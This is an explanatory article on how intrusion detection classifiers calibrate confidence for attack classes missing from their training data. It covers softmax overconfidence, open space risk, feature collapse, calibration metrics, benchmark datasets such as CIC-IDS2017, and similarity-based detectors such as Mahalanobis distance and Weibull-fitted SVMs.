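# Zero-day and open-set attack detection: how confidence is calibrated for classes a model has never seen

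## Attack detection, unseen classes and what a confidence score claims

An intrusion detection system is software, or sometimes a device, that monitors a computer or network and raises an alert when it finds signs of attack. To build many of these systems, engineers collect examples of normal traffic and of attacks, label each one, and train a machine learning model to tell them apart. The kinds of traffic in the training examples are the known classes, and a kind of attack that doesn't appear there is an unseen class. Open-set attack detection means trying to identify the known classes correctly and flag anything that belongs to none of them. Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each decision, and calibration is how closely those scores match how often the decisions are correct.

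Machine-learning papers usually call an attack from an unseen class a "zero-day attack". In security practice, the term means an attack on a vulnerability that its defenders do not yet know. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) criticise this mismatch in *Zero Day Attacks*. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) of Google's threat intelligence group use the term in the security sense and count 90 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Their count covers only cases that someone detected and disclosed. Both attackers and defenders now use AI to find such flaws. Jibunoh and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos model has identified unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (2026), Google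 announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI.

### What a detector receives and returns

Data crosses a network in packets, small units that carry addressing information and usually some content. A detector can inspect each packet, but encryption hides much of the content and the volume is enormous, so many detectors work on flows. A flow is a sequence of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and transport protocol. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) lists the features that most flow records contain, including the duration, the number of packets and bytes, and the flags that open and close a connection. Extended feature sets add statistics such as the average packet length or the gaps between packets, and can have more than 80 columns.

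A sample record in the dataset catalogue of FKIE-CAD, a German research group, begins "0, tcp, http, SF, 281, 1951". It describes a web connection that lasted less than a second, opened and closed normally, and carried 281 bytes one way and 1,951 the other. The record continues with 35 more numbers and ends with the label "normal", which a detector in use would not receive.

Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, separate detection ("is an attack occurring?") from recognition ("what kind of attack is occurring?"). The detector normally returns a label, which depends on the task, and a score. The alerts go to analysts in a security operations centre.

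Analysts need the score because they cannot read every alert. Suppose a network carries one attack for every 100 benign flows, and a detector catches 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of benign flows. By Goldschmidt and Chudá's arithmetic, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. If attacks are a hundred times rarer, it raises 10,000 false alarms for every 99 real ones. Analysts therefore sort the queue by score, start at the top and stop when time runs out, so they may never see an attack with a low score.

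### Four kinds of detector

The oldest approach is signature matching, which compares traffic with stored patterns of earlier attacks. An analyst can see from a match exactly what was found, but an attack without a stored pattern produces no alert.

A closed-set classifier learns from labelled examples and assigns every input to one of the known classes. It can generalise to variations on attacks in its training data, but it cannot output "none of these". Cruz and colleagues point out that reducing the labels to "attack" and "benign" does not remove the problem, since the classifier must still assign one of those labels to a new kind of attack, without having trained on similar examples.

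Anomaly detectors for unseen attacks train on benign traffic alone and flag whatever deviates from it. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a flow into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Engineers use the reconstruction error as the score, assuming that a network trained on benign flows will reconstruct attacks badly. Because the detector needs no attack examples, it should in principle treat old and new attacks alike. But harmless traffic also changes, and a reconfigured server can look as unusual as an intruder. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, consider the resulting false-alarm rates too high for practical use.

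Open-set recognition adds the label "unknown" to a classifier's existing classes. In the workflow Cruz and colleagues propose, the system can block an unknown input until a security expert has reviewed and labelled it, and the expert's label is then used in the next round of training. An input can be unknown without being malicious. A new but harmless application is also out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and Cruz and colleagues leave open whether a deployed detector should call it unknown.

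### Three claims behind one number

Suppose a detector returns "port scan, 0.98". A port scan probes many ports on a machine to see which respond. The 0.98 could mean three different things.

A closed-set classifier's confidence score is a **probability among the known classes**. A score of 98% for a port scan means that, if the flow belongs to some class in the training data, the chance that it is a port scan is 98%. Wilkie and colleagues write this as P(y = c | x, y ∈ 𝒴), where x is the flow, c is a class and 𝒴 is the set of known classes. The classifier usually calculates this by giving each known class a positive weight and dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The division discards the overall size of the weights. Weights of 98, 1 and 1 give the first class 0.98, and so do weights of 0.0098, 0.0001 and 0.0001, even if such tiny weights mean that the flow fits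 none of the classes.

**A probability of novelty.** This is the chance that the flow comes from an unseen class. An analyst who had it could correct the classifier's figure:

P(port scan | x) = P(port scan | x, known class) × P(known class | x)

If the probability that a flow belongs to a known class were only 0.30, the 0.98 would fall to about 0.29. The 0.30 is hard to obtain because calculating it with Bayes' rule requires knowing how common unseen attacks are and what their traffic looks like. For example, if a flow is 50 times as probable under an unseen attack as under known traffic, the probability that it is novel is about 34% when one flow in 100 comes from an unseen class, but about 0.5% when one in 10,000 does. No training set contains the frequency of unseen attacks.

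Most novelty scores only rank inputs by how unusual they are. Wilkie and colleagues explain that converting their measure into a probability would require the overall probability of seeing a given flow, which they could compute only by assuming that there are no unknown classes. They instead use a score between −1 and 1 that rises as a flow moves away from the centre of benign traffic, and they let each operations centre choose a cut-off that suits its staff.

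A score between 0 and 1 is easier to mistake for a probability than a score such as −0.2. The system in *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) produces separate confidence and risk scores, and the paper recommends using the risk score for thresholds, ranking and escalation. The risk score averaged 0.69 on the cases the system got wrong and 0.55 on the cases it got right. These scores can be useful for ordering alerts, but anyone who read them as probabilities of error would conclude that the system is wrong more than half the time.

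Analysts can work through a queue of alerts with only a ranking, but a rule such as "block the connection if an attack is more than 90% likely" needs a trustworthy probability.

### Measuring probabilities and rankings

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a class a 90% probability, that class should turn up 90% of the time, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) puts it. For a detector that states the probability p of an attack, the condition is

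P(attack | stated probability = p) = p, for every value of p.

With many classes, researchers usually check only the predicted class, testing whether predictions made with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of its day failed this test, unlike those of a decade earlier.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the failure in one number. The evaluator sorts N predictions into bins of similar confidence and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. Bins with more predictions count for more:

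ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 predictions. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 90%; on the other 400, its average confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Changing the number of bins can change the result, and a single badly wrong prediction may barely affect it, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes.

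The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the flow is an attack and 0.81 if it is not. Lower is better for both the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE), but the Brier score also rewards confident forecasts that turn out right. The intrusion detector in *Meta-Quantum Ensemble Framework for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) had an ECE of 0.0016 on one dataset and 0.0004 on another, while its Brier scores were 0.0607 and 0.0057. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated on both datasets but much less decisive on the first.

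Security teams may care most about a model's mistakes, so *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in system logs, adds "confidence on error", the average confidence of the wrong predictions. A high value is worrying where a missed attack could do serious harm. All these measures need the true label of every input, which is a problem when the true class is missing from the label set.

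Rankings call for other tools. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUROC = P(score of a positive > score of a negative), with ties counting half.

If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign flows score 0.5 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four attack-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would average 0.5. What an AUROC measures depends on which class counts as positive. Wilkie and colleagues compare attacks with benign flows in one experiment and unseen classes with known classes in another.

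AUROC does not measure calibration. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged but would make a calibrated detector's scores wrong. A detector that assigns a score of 1% to every flow, on a network where 1% of flows are attacks, is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is only 0.5, and its scores are no help in sorting a queue of alerts.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall, often written FPR@95, is closer to an analyst's workload. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the attacks, then counts the share of benign flows above it:

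FPR@95 = benign flows flagged / all benign flows, at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks.

In Wilkie and colleagues' test on eleven known kinds of attack, a plain autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.857 and an FPR@95 of 0.205, while an ordinary neural-network classifier averaged 0.9996 and 0.001. Per million benign flows, that is about 205,000 false alarms for the autoencoder and 1,000 for the classifier. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore still raise too many false alarms for people to review.

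### The datasets

Much of the evidence on unseen network attacks comes from four public datasets, all of them products of a laboratory or a simulation.

| Dataset | Year of traffic | Size | Attack types | Source of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | about 148,500 records | 32 | Simulated military network |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | 2,540,044 records | 9 | Commercial traffic generator in a university laboratory |
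| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | 2,830,743 flows | 14 | Laboratory network with scripted users |
| Lycos2017 (LYCOS-IDS2017) | 2017 | 1,837,500 flows | 13 | The CIC-IDS2017 packets, processed again |

NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of the dataset for KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining competition. Cruz and colleagues report that 78% of the original training records were duplicates. The University of New Brunswick (UNB), which published the cleaned version, reports that all 21 of its trial models classified about 98% of the original training records correctly. The cleaning removed the duplicates and increased the share of harder records. The competition data is relevant to detecting unseen classes because 24 attack types appear in the training data and another 14 appear only in the test data, according to OpenML, a dataset repository. UNB acknowledges that NSL-KDD may not represent real networks well, and the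 traffic is now 28 years old.

For UNSW-NB15, researchers at UNSW Canberra used the IXIA PerfectStorm tool to mix normal activity with synthetic attacks. They ran it twice, first with one attack per second and then with ten, according to FKIE-CAD. The tool's settings determined those rates, so a probability that depends on how common attacks are will not carry over from this dataset to a working network.

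CIC-IDS2017 covers five working days, from 3 to 7 July 2017. Software imitated 25 users throughout. Monday was free of attacks. On the other days, the researchers launched attacks on a timetable that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity has published. On Wednesday afternoon, for instance, they spent 20 minutes exploiting Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library.

Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, later found that the tool that produced the flow records had miscalculated features, misidentified protocols and split connections in the wrong place. It ended a flow at the first packet that signalled the end of a connection and recorded the remaining closing packets as new flows. These fragments look much the same in benign and malicious traffic, but some were labelled benign and others malicious. Rosay and colleagues rebuilt the flows from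 the raw packets to make Lycos2017, leaving out Thursday afternoon because they could not establish which of its flows were benign. One simple classifier's false-positive rate fell from about 22% to about 6% on the corrected data, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The repaired dataset still has few examples of the rare attacks. Wilkie and colleagues used 1,789,954 of the Lycos2017 flows and withheld two classes from training to stand in for zero-day attacks: Heartbleed and SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. Rosay and colleagues counted 11 and 12 flows in these classes, respectively. An AUROC for unseen attacks on this test is therefore based on about two dozen malicious flows, even if it is reported to six decimal places.

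## Why classifiers trained on known attacks are confident about unseen ones

A classifier often mislabels types of attack that were missing from its training data. These errors would do less harm if they came with low confidence scores, because analysts could then review the uncertain decisions. But in tests with attacks withheld from training, the scores are often high, and sometimes higher than for the kinds of traffic the classifier was trained on. The causes are the formula that produces the score, the way classifiers extend their decisions beyond the training data, the information they discard, and what the training examples imply about harmless traffic.

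### How softmax arrives at 99%

Most neural-network classifiers first compute one raw number per known class, called a logit. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of each logit, z₁ to z_K, as the weight of its class and divides it by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a detector knows benign traffic, port scans and denial-of-service attacks, and gives a flow the logits 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, so the benign class gets a probability of 403.4 / 407.1, or 0.991.

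If every feature of the flow doubles, so that it lasts twice as long and carries twice as many bytes, the logits of a linear model without a bias term also double, because each logit is a weighted sum of the features. With logits of 12, 2 and 0, the model gives the benign class a probability of 0.99995. The probability left for the other two classes falls from about 1 in 110 to about 1 in 19,000, even though the new flow may be further from every training example than the old one.

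Softmax can also give low scores, as when three equal logits give each class a third. It can give this same output for a flow that lies where three known classes overlap and for one that lies where nobody has collected any data. In *Enhancing trustworthiness in ML-based network intrusion detection with uncertainty quantification*, Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2024) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. They argue that people often misread softmax outputs as the model's confidence, even though softmax does not properly capture epistemic uncertainty.

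### Decision regions without edges

Training teaches a classifier the boundaries between known classes, but not where the data end. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave this problem its standard formulation in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, using examples from computer vision. A linear classifier divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary and labels everything on each side, however far it is from any training example. If the boundary separates dogs from frogs and birds, a raccoon may be labelled a dog because nothing limits how far the dog side extends.

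They call the region far from known data "open space" and measure how much of a class's territory lies there:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space that receives the label, and S is a large ball containing both O and the training examples of the class. Suppose a detector uses only flow duration, no training flow lasted more than 10 seconds, and the detector labels everything above 5 seconds benign. If S extends to 100 seconds, the benign region is 95 seconds long and 90 of those seconds are open space, so the open space risk is about 0.95. It rises to about 0.995 if S extends to 1,000 seconds.

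Ordinary training minimises only the error on known examples. Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimising both that error and the open space risk, with a constant that sets the balance between them. This risk is a ratio of volumes rather than a probability of being attacked, so it can be high even if no attack ever falls in the open region.

For many neural networks, confidence rises with distance from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The argument runs as follows:

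1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Take an input x and move outward along the line αx by increasing α. Beyond some distance the line stays in a single region for good.
3. In that region, the gap between the logits of classes k and r is α(v_k − v_r)·x + (a_k − a_r), where the v's and a's are fixed.
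4. The gap between the leading class and each of the others therefore grows without limit, and the softmax score of the leading class approaches 1.

The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical coefficients in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration that divides all logits by a constant, does not help because the gap still grows without limit, only more slowly.

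They contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that decay with distance from each training example. Far from the data, all the logits approach zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. By their bound, with five classes, a decay rate of 1 and coefficients that differ by at most 10 in total, every class probability is within 0.01 of 0.2 once the input is at least 2.31 units from the nearest training example. High confidence far from the data therefore depends on the function that computes the logits.

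It is less certain how much of this applies to network traffic. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Nor does it directly apply to detectors that read packet bytes scaled to that range. Durations and byte counts have no such limit, but engineers often compress them with logarithms, and an unseen attack may still fall well inside the range of the training data.

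Far from the training data, a decision tree's scores stop changing. A tree uses a series of thresholds to sort each flow into a final group, or leaf. In the random forests that Talpini and colleagues describe, each tree returns the share of each class among the training samples in the leaf, and the forest averages these shares across its trees. If one tree's leaf for "longer than 5 seconds" holds 98 benign flows and 2 attacks, that tree gives a six-second flow and a six-hour flow the same score of 0.98 for benign. Feng and Pasquali (2024) add in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* that, if the forest's own groupings define similarity, all points in an unbounded region like this one may have exactly the same similarity to the training data. This measure can therefore fail to show that a flow is far from that data.

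XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, extrapolates in the same flat way. In the benchmarks of *VX-One* (2026), a paper on triage at the network edge, it named known attacks most accurately but confidently assigned attacks from unseen families to known ones.

### Feature collapse

An input can be unusual in its raw form and still look ordinary by the time it reaches a network's last layer. Training favours information that separates the known classes, and the layers may discard the rest. For example, if a layer outputs only the sum of two features, the inputs (9, 1) and (5, 5) both become 10. Later layers then can't distinguish a new attack from benign traffic if the two differ only in how that total is split between the features.

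Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAFE-NID*, a study of detectors that classify individual packets, that feature collapse produces high confidence by placing unseen inputs close to known ones. They add that it gets worse when some classes are much rarer than others. The result on ReLU networks requires extreme inputs, but feature collapse does not.

They also looked for feature collapse in three kinds of network by computing novelty scores from different layers and checking how well the scores separated unseen attacks from familiar traffic. In a fully connected network and a transformer, the last hidden layer generally did worse than earlier ones, as expected under feature collapse. In a convolutional network, which scans its input for local patterns, the later layers mostly did better. The risk of feature collapse therefore varies with the architecture.

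### What known attacks teach about harmless traffic

A classifier can also be confident because it has learned a rule that was true of all its training data. Wilkie and colleagues express the underlying assumption as an equation, where y′ says whether flow x is an attack and 𝒴 is again the set of known classes:

P(y′ | x, y ∈ 𝒴) = P(y′ | x)

Training estimates the left side, but a deployed detector needs the right side, which also accounts for unrecorded attacks. The two sides are equal only if features that indicate harmless traffic among the known classes still indicate it when new attacks appear. Wilkie and colleagues note that this does not hold in practice.

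Matejek and colleagues measured the effect on CIC-IDS2017. They trained one model on every attack type and fourteen further models that each lacked one type, then counted how many packets of each type the models labelled malicious. They trained on equal numbers of benign and malicious packets and averaged over ten random splits. These are some of the results for the convolutional network:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Detected when in training | Detected when withheld |
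|---|---|---|---|
| Web brute force | Guesses passwords on a website | 99.97% | 94.4% |
| DoS Hulk | Floods a web server with requests | 100% | 75.3% |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants a script in a web page | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| DDoS | Floods a server from several machines | 100% | 21.5% |
| DoS Slowloris | Ties up a server with very slow requests | 99.96% | 17.4% |
| Bot | Controls an infected machine remotely | 94.2% | 9.5% |
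| Infiltration | Works from a compromised machine inside the network | 99.5% | 7.8% |
| FTP-Patator | Guesses passwords for file transfer | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| SSH-Patator | Guesses passwords for remote login | 99.98% | 0.3% |
| Heartbleed | Reads a server's memory through an encryption flaw | 44.2% | 0.02% |

According to the paper's abstract, existing models correctly classify only 1% of novel attacks. That figure describes the bottom three rows, but the full range is far wider. Matejek and colleagues believe detection remains good when a withheld attack resembles one left in the training data. When web brute force was withheld, for example, two other web attacks remained. The Heartbleed row is harder to interpret because the network missed more than half of the Heartbleed packets even after training on them.

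The collapse on FTP-Patator is surprising because SSH-Patator, which also guesses passwords, was still in the training data. The dataset's packet counts may explain it. FTP uses port 21, and the detector receives a feature that marks this port. Matejek and colleagues count 17,975 malicious packets sent from port 21 and 17,947 sent to it, which add up to 35,922, exactly the number of FTP-Patator packets in the dataset. Without FTP-Patator, about 71,000 packets on port 21 remain, all benign, so the rule "port 21 means harmless" would have made no mistakes on the training data. The counts for SSH-Patator and port 22 match in the same way, at 90,245. Nobody has tested whether the port features caused the collapse, which would require retraining the models without them.

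The same kind of rule can also make harmless traffic look malicious. When Matejek and colleagues trained models on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on CIC-IDS2017, the models labelled only 18% of benign packets correctly. The detector groups ports 443 and 444 together as encrypted web traffic. On those ports, UNSW-NB15 has 662 malicious packets and no benign ones, while CIC-IDS2017 has more than 10 million benign packets. Models trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on UNSW-NB15 recognised between 0.3% and 11% of the packets in each attack category. Classifiers apply whatever associations their training data contained to new traffic, and have no built-in tendency to call it benign.

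Detection rates for the same withheld attack can differ sharply between detectors. *A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports detecting 99.87% of FTP-Patator and 90.17% of Slowloris using calibrated anomaly scores, with both attacks withheld from training. FTP-Patator is therefore not inherently hard to detect, but a classifier that has learned to treat similar traffic as harmless will still miss it.

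Detectors trained on the same data and set to the same false-alarm rate can differ widely in how many unseen attacks they catch. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested four detectors on flows from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Zaro withheld whole families of attacks from training, so FTP-Patator and SSH-Patator were withheld together. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of benign flows, and the test was repeated with five random seeds. All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. On withheld families, the average detection rate was 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost, 25.8% for a convolutional network and 22.8% for a transformer. Averaged over the families, the transformer scored about 77% of unseen attack flows as less suspicious than the top 1% of benign flows.

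### When the unseen attack gets the higher confidence

A missed attack might still be detectable if the classifier were less confident than usual. The simplest novelty score therefore treats a low maximum softmax probability as a sign of an unseen class. Matejek and colleagues tested this score on three withheld attacks, which they chose because they had many packets and detection had dropped steeply. An AUROC of 1 would mean that every unseen packet received lower confidence than every familiar one.

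| Withheld attack | Transformer | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-Patator | 0.40 ± 0.22 | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.61 ± 0.09 |
| Infiltration | 0.32 ± 0.21 | 0.66 ± 0.19 | 0.77 ± 0.06 |
| SSH-Patator | 0.19 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |

All three of the transformer's averages are below 0.5, the level expected by chance, so it tended to be more confident about unseen attacks than about familiar traffic. With SSH-Patator, the unseen packet had the higher confidence in about 81% of comparisons. If analysts accepted false alarms on 5% of familiar packets, they would catch 0.2% of the SSH-Patator packets using the score, compared with 5% by picking packets at random. The other two results are less certain because their standard deviations over the ten splits are about as large as their distances from 0.5, or larger. In those two cases, some of the trained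 transformers were probably less confident about the unseen attacks than about familiar traffic.

The transformer was also the most accurate of the three networks on known traffic from this dataset, at 99.65%. Feng and Pasquali cite evidence that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes are usually better at rejecting unknown ones. That did not happen here, though the three accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point.

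On the transformer, the energy score gave AUROCs of 0.41, 0.30 and 0.18, almost the same as softmax. The energy score uses the combined size of the logits, which softmax discards when it divides by the total, so it should have done much better if that division were the main problem. The logits themselves were already misleading. A score based on one of the transformer's intermediate layers separated the same attacks well, so the network still had the relevant information at that layer and lost it in the final ones.

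Wilkie and colleagues found an even more extreme reversal with network flows. Their ordinary neural network, trained to separate attacks from benign traffic, had an average AUROC of 0.072 on withheld Heartbleed attacks over 20 training runs. This means it rated the benign flow as more suspicious than the Heartbleed flow in about 93% of comparisons. Catching 95% of the Heartbleed flows would cause false alarms on 99.4% of benign traffic. The same network had an AUROC of 0.996 on withheld SQL injection attacks.

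The network's ranking was nearly perfect on one attack and almost completely reversed on the other, so its mean AUROC of 0.53 misleadingly looks like random guessing. Repeating the training showed that the reversal was not a fluke of one run. However, all 20 runs used the same dataset, which has 11 Heartbleed flows, so the repetition does not make up for the small sample.

### Calibration when new attack types arrive

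New attack types can also worsen calibration. Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, tested this with logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. Alalawi trained each classifier on 60% of a dataset's training file, then measured its expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out records from the same file and on the dataset's official test file.

NSL-KDD's test file includes attack types that never occur in training (17, according to Alalawi), as does the test file of the competition data it came from. In UNSW-NB15, the training and test files have the same attack categories. The results below are averages over three random splits.

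| Dataset | Classifier | ECE, same file | ECE, official test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 |
| NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.006 | 0.170 |
| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 |

On NSL-KDD, the models' probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated on familiar data but far too high on unfamiliar data. XGBoost's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. On UNSW-NB15, the calibration errors were much smaller, and the random forest's fell slightly.

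To test whether a larger difference between training and test files could explain the gap in calibration, Alalawi trained another classifier to tell the two files apart in each dataset. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15, so both test files differ clearly from their training files. The two figures are not directly comparable because the datasets have different features, but the gap between them is small next to the gap in calibration. Alalawi concludes that the kind of change matters more than its size. The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled experiment, since NSL-KDD's test file also has a different mix of the known classes and the study does not report calibration separately for the 17 new types.

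The breakdown by category shows where XGBoost went wrong on the NSL-KDD test file. For each category, the calibration error compares the probability the model assigns to it with how often it is the correct category.

| Category | Calibration error | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.203 | 97% |
| Denial of service | 0.065 | 83% |
| Probing | 0.034 | 64% |
| Remote-to-Local (an outsider gains access to a machine) | 0.116 | 8% |
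| User-to-Root (a user gains administrator rights) | 0.002 | 10% |

The largest error is in the normal category, because the model gave many attacks a high probability of being normal traffic. It recognised only 8% of the Remote-to-Local attacks.

In the User-to-Root row, the calibration error is tiny even though the model missed 90% of the attacks. Only 67 of the test file's 22,544 records belong to this category, so a model that always assigned it zero probability would have a calibration error of 0.003.

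### Are the dangerous attacks the ones that look benign?

Alalawi isolated the effect of a new attack by removing one attack family at a time from the UNSW-NB15 data used to train an XGBoost model, which separates attacks from benign traffic. For six of the seven families, detection barely fell and stayed at or above 98%. The exception was Fuzzers, which send malformed or random input to a program to make it fail. Their detection rate fell from 90% to 40%, and the model gave them an average probability of 0.59 of being benign.

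Alalawi then measured how well a classifier trained on labelled examples of each family could tell that family apart from benign traffic. The AUROC was 0.942 for Fuzzers and at least 0.998 for each of the other six. Distance from other attacks did not explain the failure, because Shellcode and Worms were slightly more distinct from the other attacks than Fuzzers were, and the model still caught them. These results suggest that unseen attacks are dangerous when they resemble benign traffic. This also fits NSL-KDD, where earlier research had found that Remote-to-Local and User-to-Root attacks look most like normal connections.

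Alalawi rightly calls this an association rather than a demonstrated mechanism. Only one family failed, the difference in separability is modest, and the analysis does not control for other differences between the families. For example, Fuzzers were already the hardest family to detect when the model had trained on them. The experiment also used a two-class model on UNSW-NB15, while the large calibration errors came from a five-class model on NSL-KDD. An average benign probability of 0.59 is also a mild error compared with the near-certainty that keeps an unseen attack out of an analyst's queue.

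The two withheld attacks in the study by Wilkie and colleagues show the opposite pattern. Seven of the study's detectors trained only on benign traffic, so their scores indicate how much an attack resembles it. These detectors had AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.9998 on Heartbleed, which means that it looks very unlike benign traffic, yet the ordinary classifier ranked it as safer than almost everything else. On SQL injection, their AUROCs were only 0.69 to 0.88, so it looks much more like benign traffic, but the classifier caught it almost perfectly. The classifier had trained on two other web attacks, which may have helped.

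A rival explanation fits Heartbleed better. Sarhan and colleagues, cited by Zaro, found that detectors fail on attack groups whose features differ markedly from those of the training attacks. But Shellcode and Worms are evidence against this explanation, because they were the most distinct from the other attacks in Alalawi's test and the model still detected at least 99% of them.

Whether a classifier misses a new attack depends on which side of its learned boundary the attack falls, so neither kind of resemblance is enough to predict a miss. Fuzzers may fall on the benign side because they overlap with benign traffic. FTP-Patator may fall there because all the other traffic on its port was harmless. Heartbleed may lie far from both classes, in open space that the classifier happened to label benign. If so, a detector that measures distance from benign traffic should catch Heartbleed easily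 and Fuzzers less reliably.

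## Confidence from similarity to known traffic

A classifier can be confident about a flow that resembles nothing in its training data. Similarity methods measure the resemblance directly, usually in four steps:

1. Represent the input as a list of numbers. These can be its raw features or the values that a neural network computes in one of its layers.
2. Summarise each known class in the same space, for example by its average training example, a fitted probability distribution or a prototype derived from a text description.
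3. Measure how close the input is to the nearest known class, or to the class that the classifier predicted.
4. Treat low closeness as a sign of an unseen class.

The methods measure closeness differently, but all assume that inputs from unseen classes lie further from the known classes than inputs from known classes do.

### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats all features alike and ignores the relations between them. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for both:

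D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the input, μ is the average of a known class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between x and the average.

Suppose benign flows have 20 packets on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and carry 12 kilobytes, with a standard deviation of 3. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, since more packets usually carry more data. Flow A has 30 packets and 18 kilobytes, while flow B has 30 packets and only 6 kilobytes. Both flows are two standard deviations from the average on each feature, so a distance that ignores the correlation puts them equally far away, at about 2.8. For two features that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have correlation ρ, the Mahalanobis formula becomes

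D² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

For flow A, D² = (4 + 4 − 7.2) / 0.19 = 4.2, so D is about 2.1. For flow B, D² = (4 + 4 + 7.2) / 0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9. Flow A is a large but ordinary transfer, whereas flow B consists of many nearly empty packets, a pattern that is rare in benign traffic.

If the two features followed a Gaussian distribution exactly, a fraction exp(−D²/2) of benign flows would be at least a distance D from the centre. That is about 12% for flow A and 4 in 10¹⁸ for flow B. Real traffic is not Gaussian enough to justify the second figure. Even an accurate figure would only give the rarity of such flows among benign traffic, not the probability that flow B is an attack.

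### Weibull fits and OpenMax

The bulk of the data determines the shape of a fitted Gaussian, but the decision to reject an input depends on the edge of the class. Engineers can instead use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. They fit one of its standard curves, the Weibull distribution, to only the most extreme training examples.

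Cruz and colleagues applied this idea to intrusion detection in 2017. They compared two support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate classes by the widest possible margin. One used Platt scaling, which converts an input's distance from the boundary between classes into a probability with an S-shaped curve. That probability approaches 1 as the input moves away from the boundary, even if no training data lies nearby. The other, called the W-SVM, used Weibull fits. Its probabilities fall to zero away from the training data, which limits open space risk.

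They tested both on the KDD Cup 1999 data, using the names of individual attacks as classes. With no option to reject an input, the Platt version classified 91.1% of the test records correctly and the W-SVM 90.1%. When the researchers rejected inputs with low probabilities, both versions reached 91.5%. More than 95% of the test records came from known classes, however, so overall accuracy depended very little on the unseen ones. Cruz and colleagues therefore gave the unseen classes an explicit weight w, the "cost of unknown":

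weighted accuracy = w × accuracy on unseen classes + (1 − w) × accuracy on known classes

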